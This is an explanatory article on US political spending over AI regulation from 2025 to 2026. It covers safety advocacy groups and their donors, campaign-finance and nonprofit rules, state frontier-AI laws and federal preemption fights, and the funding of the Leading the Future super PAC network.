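# Industry political spending and attacks on AI safety advocacy in the United States from 2025

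## Who were the AI safety advocates, and what may they and companies spend on politics?

Since 2025 the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) has been contested in American elections as well as in Congress and the state legislatures. Until then, a few small non-profit groups and the academics around them had carried out AI safety advocacy, meaning campaigning, research and lobbying for rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In 2025 AI investors and executives put more than $100 million behind political committees that oppose strict rules. Officials in the Trump White House accused Anthropic, an AI company that favours some regulation, of scaremongering for its own gain. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent subpoenas to non-profit groups that had criticised it. Much of the conflict was about where each side got its money and how American law allows each kind of money to be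 spent.

### The safety groups and their donors

Five groups played leading roles in AI safety advocacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which the researcher Dan Hendrycks runs from San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, had asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the large laboratories did.

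Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a youth group that Sneha Revanur started as a teenager to fight the use of algorithms in California's bail decisions, and it later took up AI safety. Encode and the lobbying arm of CAIS co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That December, Encode filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The Midas Project, a very small watchdog led by Tyler Johnston, checks whether AI companies keep the safety promises they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington.

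The largest funder of the wider field was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2025 it had put hundreds of millions of dollars into work on AI risk, including grants to CAIS. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped build Skype, co-founded FLI and funded a good deal of other safety work. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum network, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Encode got part of its money from other sources, including Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder.

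Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn came to AI safety through, or alongside, effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. An AFP explainer, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026, traces the movement to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least a tenth of their income.

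Global poverty and factory-farmed animals remain two of EA's three main causes. The third is global catastrophic risk, which Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to EA, called "the most controversial one". Suppose a grant lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and many more if future generations also count, as they do in the branch of EA called longtermism. Few other donors were paying for such work, so EA donors also expected an extra dollar to go further there. The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point, because nobody can run a trial on extinction, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets can base its estimate of lives saved on trials. The explainer in The Standard traces much of EA's concern with AI to the rationalists, an overlapping group that formed online around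 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that a machine far more intelligent than people might kill everyone.

### The companies and the investors

Some of the same people and money also backed the AI companies. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, in part to guard against the danger Musk saw in AI, and Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto billionaire and vocal advocate of EA, was another early investor. He received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but the ties are close enough that any claim that Anthropic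 and the safety funders are independent of each other needs evidence in each case.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, publishes the trained weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Rules that hold developers responsible for how others use their models would therefore burden it heavily. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many AI start-ups. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, and he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposed. He and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024.

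### The change of administration in January 2025

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government when they were training the largest models and to share the results of their safety tests. It was the closest thing the country had to a federal safety rule for the most advanced systems. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review the actions they had taken under it and to suspend or rescind any that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

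Trump also chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post the press called "AI czar". Sacks worked for the government part-time and kept his position at his firm, Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior policy adviser on AI. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Safety groups now had few allies in the executive branch, so state legislatures, which were considering several AI bills, mattered more to them.

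### The rules on political money

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, decides what non-profit groups may do without losing their tax exemption. An organisation active in politics has to satisfy both agencies. States set their own rules for state elections.

Federal law caps donations made directly to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists the cap for an individual as $3,500 per election. A primary and a general election count separately, so one person can normally give a candidate $7,000. These caps apply from 6 November 2024 to 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections (Stoetzer, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*, FEC, 2025). A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may sponsor a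 political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary gifts from people connected with the company, such as managers and shareholders, and gives limited sums to candidates.

Spending to influence a campaign has no cap if it is independent. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a communication that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution, which is subject to caps, or illegal if the spender is a company.

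According to the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)*, a super PAC may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs to pay for independent expenditures, but it may not give to candidates. Super PACs date from 2010. That year, according to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*, the appeals court in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* decided that the Constitution does not allow a cap on gifts to a group whose only election spending is independent.

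According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may not give to these committees. The ban on foreign nationals matters particularly for AI safety, since Tallinn is an Estonian citizen and Buterin a Canadian one, and foreigners without permanent residence in the United States may not fund American elections by any route. The ban on contractors matters to AI companies that sell to the government, although their executives may still give their own money.

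One of the two main kinds of non-profit is the 501(c)(3), named after its section of the tax code. It is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, it faces an absolute ban on supporting or opposing any candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. It can still hold candidate forums and register voters if it favours no candidate.

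Charities may lobby in moderation. Chung (2024) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for Congress, that most charities are subject to a vague rule that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of their activities. They can instead choose a test with set dollar limits, which the IRS describes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under this test, a charity may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, then a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Much policy work does not count as lobbying. Chung's examples are non-partisan research, testimony that a legislature has formally requested, and contact with government agencies on matters other than legislation.

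Charitable foundations, which supply much of the safety field's money, face stricter rules. A private foundation must pay a 20 per cent tax on anything it spends on lobbying. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, it may still fund a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, gives its donors no charitable deduction but has far more political freedom. The IRS lets it make lobbying its primary activity. It may also do election work, as long as that is not its primary activity, but no official figure defines "primary". To be cautious, Bolder Advocacy's *Election Year Activities for 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations* (2018) advised keeping political spending to 30 or 40 per cent of the total. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* describes groups with an "aggressive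 posture" that go to 49 per cent. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record number of public comments. Chung notes that Congress has since denied it the money to write new ones.

The two kinds of group, and the committees, also differ in what they must disclose about their donors. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019) explains that every PAC, including super PACs, must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. A 501(c)(4) tells the IRS the size of the large gifts it receives but not who gave them. If it makes independent expenditures, it must report what it spent to the FEC. The FEC (2010) set the deadline at 48 hours for sums of $10,000 or more, and at 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before a vote.

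The donors who paid for the advertisement are harder to identify. In 2018 a federal court struck down a rule that let such groups name only the donors who had given for the particular expenditure. In *Policy Statement*, FEC commissioners Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor (2022) wrote that the agency had still not given clear guidance on what groups must report instead. A 501(c)(4) may also give to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the non-profit but not its donors.

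### What $1 million can do

Suppose an American donor has $1 million to spend on AI politics before the 2026 midterms, and the non-profit she picks has no other income that year.

| Recipient | Lobbying | Elections | Public learns her name | Tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | up to $175,000 | nothing | usually no | yes |
| 501(c)(4) group | all of it | about $300,000 to $490,000 | usually no | no |
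| Super PAC | limited | all of it, independently | yes | no |
| One candidate | not applicable | $7,000 | yes | no |

The charity's $175,000 limit assumes that it has chosen the fixed-sum test, which allows 20 per cent of the first $500,000 ($100,000) and 15 per cent of the second ($75,000). Only $43,750 of that may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. The other $825,000 of its budget can pay for research, public education and conferences. Larger charities may spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit reaches its $1 million ceiling when a charity spends $17 million a year, about 6 per cent of its budget, and a charity spending $50 million may use only 2 per cent.

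A 501(c)(4) that receives $1 million from a donor can spend all of it on passing or stopping a bill, or perhaps a third to just under half of it on a race. A super PAC can spend all of it on advertisements for or against a single candidate. The candidate's campaign can accept only $7,000 from her, so it would need 142 other donors to give the same amount to raise $1 million. Campaigns still value direct contributions highly because the candidate controls the message and because broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election, a discount that super PACs do not get.

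Because the AI safety field relied on charitable grants, most of its money could not be spent on elections, either directly or through a super PAC. Supporters who wanted to counter an industry super PAC had to raise new money without the tax deduction for charitable gifts. For a donor paying the top federal income tax rate of 37 per cent in 2025, a $1 million gift to charity could cost as little as $630,000 after the deduction, while $1 million to a super PAC cost the full amount. Investors and companies get no deduction for super PAC gifts either, but they had not already committed their money to charity, and a venture capital firm can spend its own funds on purposes that are not charitable.

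These limits apply to the grants, not to the people who make them. Moskovitz gave large sums to Democratic committees in earlier presidential elections and could do so again. CAIS already had a 501(c)(4) arm, and ARI was itself a 501(c)(4). Chung notes that a charity's staff may also take part in campaigns as private citizens if the organisation lends no support. Each of them could therefore give a candidate $7,000.

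## Which AI laws were the two sides fighting over?

The United States had no general law on AI when the political spending began in 2025, and it still has none as of December 2026. The rules AI companies had to plan for came from the states, so the industry's main request to Washington was preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress can set a ceiling, which is a national rule that states may not exceed, or a floor, which is a minimum that states may add to. When Congress has blocked stricter state laws, it has usually written a national rule at the same time, as it did for food labels in 1990, but the first AI preemption proposals contained no such rule.

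### One rulebook or fifty

A company that offers a chatbot online offers it in every state at once. If the states' rules differ, it must either build several versions or apply the strictest rule everywhere, which in effect lets California legislators decide what people in Ohio may use. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states" (Fortune, 2025).

Small firms have the most to lose from such a patchwork, because reading and obeying a statute costs a firm with ten employees nearly as much as one with ten thousand. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this case at a Washington panel in December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported his warning that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became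 too difficult. His example was that some state online safety laws require a site to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it can use to do so.

CCIA's chief economist has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the whole sum depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The economist counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count is firmer but is a poor measure of regulatory burden, since a ban on sexual deepfakes and a licensing scheme for developers would each count as one law.

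Opponents of preemption point out that Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while many states have written their own. If Congress had blocked state laws first and promised a federal one later, the country might now have no such laws. State laws also give companies a reason to accept a federal law, and a company that has already won preemption has less reason to bargain. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who sat on the same panel as Schruers, argued that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government.

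Both sides overstate their case somewhat. The complaint about small firms is strong against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which reached far beyond the large laboratories by putting duties on businesses that used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It is much weaker against state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because those laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. On the other side, AI companies would still be subject to laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination if state AI laws were blocked. The duties at risk are those that apply before anyone is hurt, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting a near miss, which matter most to AI safety advocates.

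### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The text barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium. Before the floor vote the sponsors limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

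In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money from BEAD, a programme worth about $42 billion that pays states to extend broadband. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), the final version required states that wanted a share of $500 million in additional BEAD money to freeze enforcement of their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put far more money at risk because the Commerce Department could use it to claw back BEAD money already committed to states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*.

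David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology advisers, wanted the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The opponents came from both parties and from well outside the AI safety field. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. Child safety groups, consumer groups, musicians and some conservative organisations also opposed it. Many of these opponents cared little about extinction or rogue AI and wanted to keep state laws on deepfakes, chatbots for children and the use of artists' voices.

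Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitation, was the pivotal senator for a few days. She and Cruz agreed to cut the freeze to five years and exempt certain kinds of state law, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. She then dropped the deal because, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, until Congress had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

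On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted against his own text once he could see that he had lost, and other supporters of preemption probably did the same. Still, the industry had failed to keep the Republicans, who controlled both chambers, behind the moratorium. Its allies announced the super PAC network Leading the Future the following month.

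### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders next looked for a way to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump urged Congress to replace the states' rules with a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, as did Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final version left it out.

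Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Its instructions were addressed to federal agencies:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered "onerous", and states on the list would lose BEAD money left over after they had paid for building networks.
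- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission had to look for ways to use their existing powers against state rules.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress that spared state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

None of this repeals a state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using authority that Congress gave it, can override a state statute, and a court has to agree that the state and federal laws conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument from the start. Withholding money is also open to challenge, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach conditions to federal grants.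 The FTC has the clearest route to overriding state laws. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Such a statement would give the agency's reading of the law, which judges need not accept.

The order could make legislating harder for states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement. EPIC said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's business groups and Polis had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the new law.

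The clearest case of White House pressure without preemption is in Utah. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" and that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator of his own party in a primary, 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

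### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

The industry's alarm about state law began with SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by Encode and the lobbying arm of CAIS. Its author, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, aimed it at models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation caused death, injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

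OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency over liability. Wiener based SB 53 on much the same ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with Anthropic's endorsement, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

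SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places more duties on larger developers. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new model's uses and limits when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

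SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation. The two differ most, though, in what the state can punish. SB 53 forbids a large company to hide its safety plan, misstate its risks or break its published plan. It does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and a company can comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

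### New York: the RAISE Act and Hochul's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill, by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. SB 1047 had included this ban, but SB 53 left it out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and lawmakers passed the agreed changes in early 2026.

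Hochul's changes brought the act close to California's text. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced a test based on a developer's training spending with SB 53's revenue test. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. It also gained an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office and pay fees to fund it.

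| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | models costing over $100 million to train | developers with over $500 million in revenue | developers that spent over $100 million on training | developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
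| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Leading the Future had attacked the bill as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. It accepted the amended version, apparently because that version closely matched California's SB 53. A company that already complied with SB 53 had to add little beyond faster incident reports, a registration and a fee, and nearly identical laws in two big states come close to the uniform standard that the industry says it wants. But the network kept spending to keep Bores out of Congress. He had written the stricter version, and in Congress he could help decide whether federal law would preempt state AI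 laws.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

By 2026 the industry and its allies in Congress were proposing federal rules alongside a freeze on state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state laws before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, changed her mind, according to LawAI, a research institute for AI law. In June 2026 the two published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set federal safety rules and freeze related state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter opposing the freeze was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

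Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption and introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the bill goes further than the state laws it would displace. Like those laws, it covers models starting at 10²⁶ training operations. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pass an independent audit every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to give a federally licensed verifier continuing access to their records. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods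 of 90 days.

In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute, SB 315, as the clause's targets. States would keep their rules on children, on their own purchases and on businesses that deploy AI. That won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Those replacements could take a long time, because the bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements and federal agencies often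 miss such deadlines.

A Senate version made less progress. Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a bill that would override state laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risk and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

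OpenAI changed its request during the same weeks. In March 2025 it had asked the administration to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This was a real concession on whether there should be binding rules, but such rules could either limit what states may require or set a minimum that states could exceed. A company may accept binding federal rules partly because they would replace state rules.

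The balance on preemption shifted when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one and keep those that are more protective. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Schruers and Butler disagreed about this approach at the December panel. Schruers wanted one national standard, while Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle direct conflicts. A floor is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether a state law that is stricter on audits but looser on incident reports counts as more protective.

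Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. They will hold at least 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, but most bills need 60 votes there to end debate. They will also hold at least 259 House seats, 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. Any federal law will need Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's signature, so supporters of preemption can still insist that the law include it. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz said he hoped for agreement in the new Congress on "addressing catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act lapses with the old Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

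The states' laws stand until Congress acts. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 after Governor Ned Lamont rejected CCIA's request for a veto. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature as a senator.

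## Who paid for the pro-AI super PACs, and how do they work?

The investors behind the pro-AI super PACs borrowed their method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2023, crypto companies and investors, mainly Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, started a super PAC called Fairshake to win friendlier rules from Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules, and spending on allies or possible allies in both parties.

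In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California, in a Senate primary that she lost. That autumn one of its affiliates spent about $40 million in Ohio to help Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee. Fairshake spent nearly $200 million in all, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026), a Greek article that draws on MarketWatch.

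The money probably didn't decide the Ohio race. Trump carried the state by 11 points and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown ran well ahead of his party. But the threat of such spending works on any politician who believes in it. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted in June 2025 for the crypto industry's main bill, on digital tokens pegged to the dollar.

### What Leading the Future copied

Particle News' *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC* describes Leading the Future's plan at its launch in August 2025 as modelled on Fairshake, and some of the same people ran both. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman. He comes from Democratic politics and was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, comes from Republican politics.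 He founded the digital firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign.

Andreessen Horowitz paid for both efforts. Before the launch, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, talked with Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and had helped start Fairshake.

Leading the Future also copied the use of a separate committee for each party, since voters may distrust an advertisement from a group that also spends money on the other party's candidates. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks industry money in politics, notes that this structure lets the network back friendly candidates in both parties while opposing those who want stronger oversight.

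The network's spending on the 2026 primaries closely followed the Fairshake pattern. By 26 October it had spent about $27.4 million on them. About $10.2 million supported 21 Republicans and $9.1 million supported 14 Democrats, an average of roughly $550,000 per candidate. The Republicans included Jay Obernolte, who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The network spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for a House seat in Manhattan.

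Bores was also the network's first public target, in November 2025. He was then far from the front-runner, and the attack gave his campaign a lift, as Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Leading the Future had taken that risk by attacking a little-known state legislator, which made him better known for the position it wanted to defeat. Fairshake had picked opponents whom voters already knew.

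### The parts of the network and their donors

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. It raises money and passes it on, but it does not buy advertisements itself. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed no independent expenditures at all by the main committee as of June 2026. Four other bodies do the spending:

- American Mission, a super PAC registered on 20 August 2025, supports Republicans.
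- Think Big, a super PAC registered on 15 October 2025, supports Democrats. Its mission statement is almost word for word that of American Mission, with the party changed.
- American Mission Florida is a state committee that has supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor. The sitting governor, Ron DeSantis, had objected to preemption, so the choice of his successor mattered to the industry.
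- Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) under Nathan Leamer, pays for campaigns about AI policy and does not have to name its donors.

The network says it wants a "national regulatory framework" for AI. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, calls the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That fairly describes what the industry asked Congress for in 2025, although a framework could also include federal safety rules. Moffatt and Vlasto argue that leadership in AI will determine economic growth and national security. They say they support candidates who will pass a framework that creates jobs and protects users and families, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

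The main committee received $50.1 million in contributions from four sources in 2025, according to its year-end filing with the Federal Election Commission. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000. In February 2026 Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million, the only contribution the committee received in the first quarter of that year.

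Two other investors gave directly to the affiliates. The venture capitalist Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to belong to the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Both men were among the named backers at the launch, but each gave about 1 per cent or less of the combined total from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz.

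OpenAI does not appear in these filings as a donor. Brockman gave in his own name, although Lehane advised him on his political spending and Brockman described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission. The filings therefore don't show that Leading the Future is "OpenAI's super PAC", as some critics call it. But OpenAI's president and his wife together gave a third of the main committee's disclosed contributions, and the company's chief lobbyist helped plan the network. In autumn 2026 the Brockmans dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

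### One dollar from Menlo Park to a television set

The filings show most of the path the money took. For example, Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in 2026.

1. On 11 February the firm, based in Menlo Park, California, pays the dollar to Leading the Future. Because the FEC treats such a gift as coming from the firm's partners, the filing credits half of it to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz.
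2. On 24 February Leading the Future sends $5 million to Think Big and $5 million to American Mission. Suppose the dollar goes to Think Big. (On 4 March another $3 million goes to American Mission Florida.)
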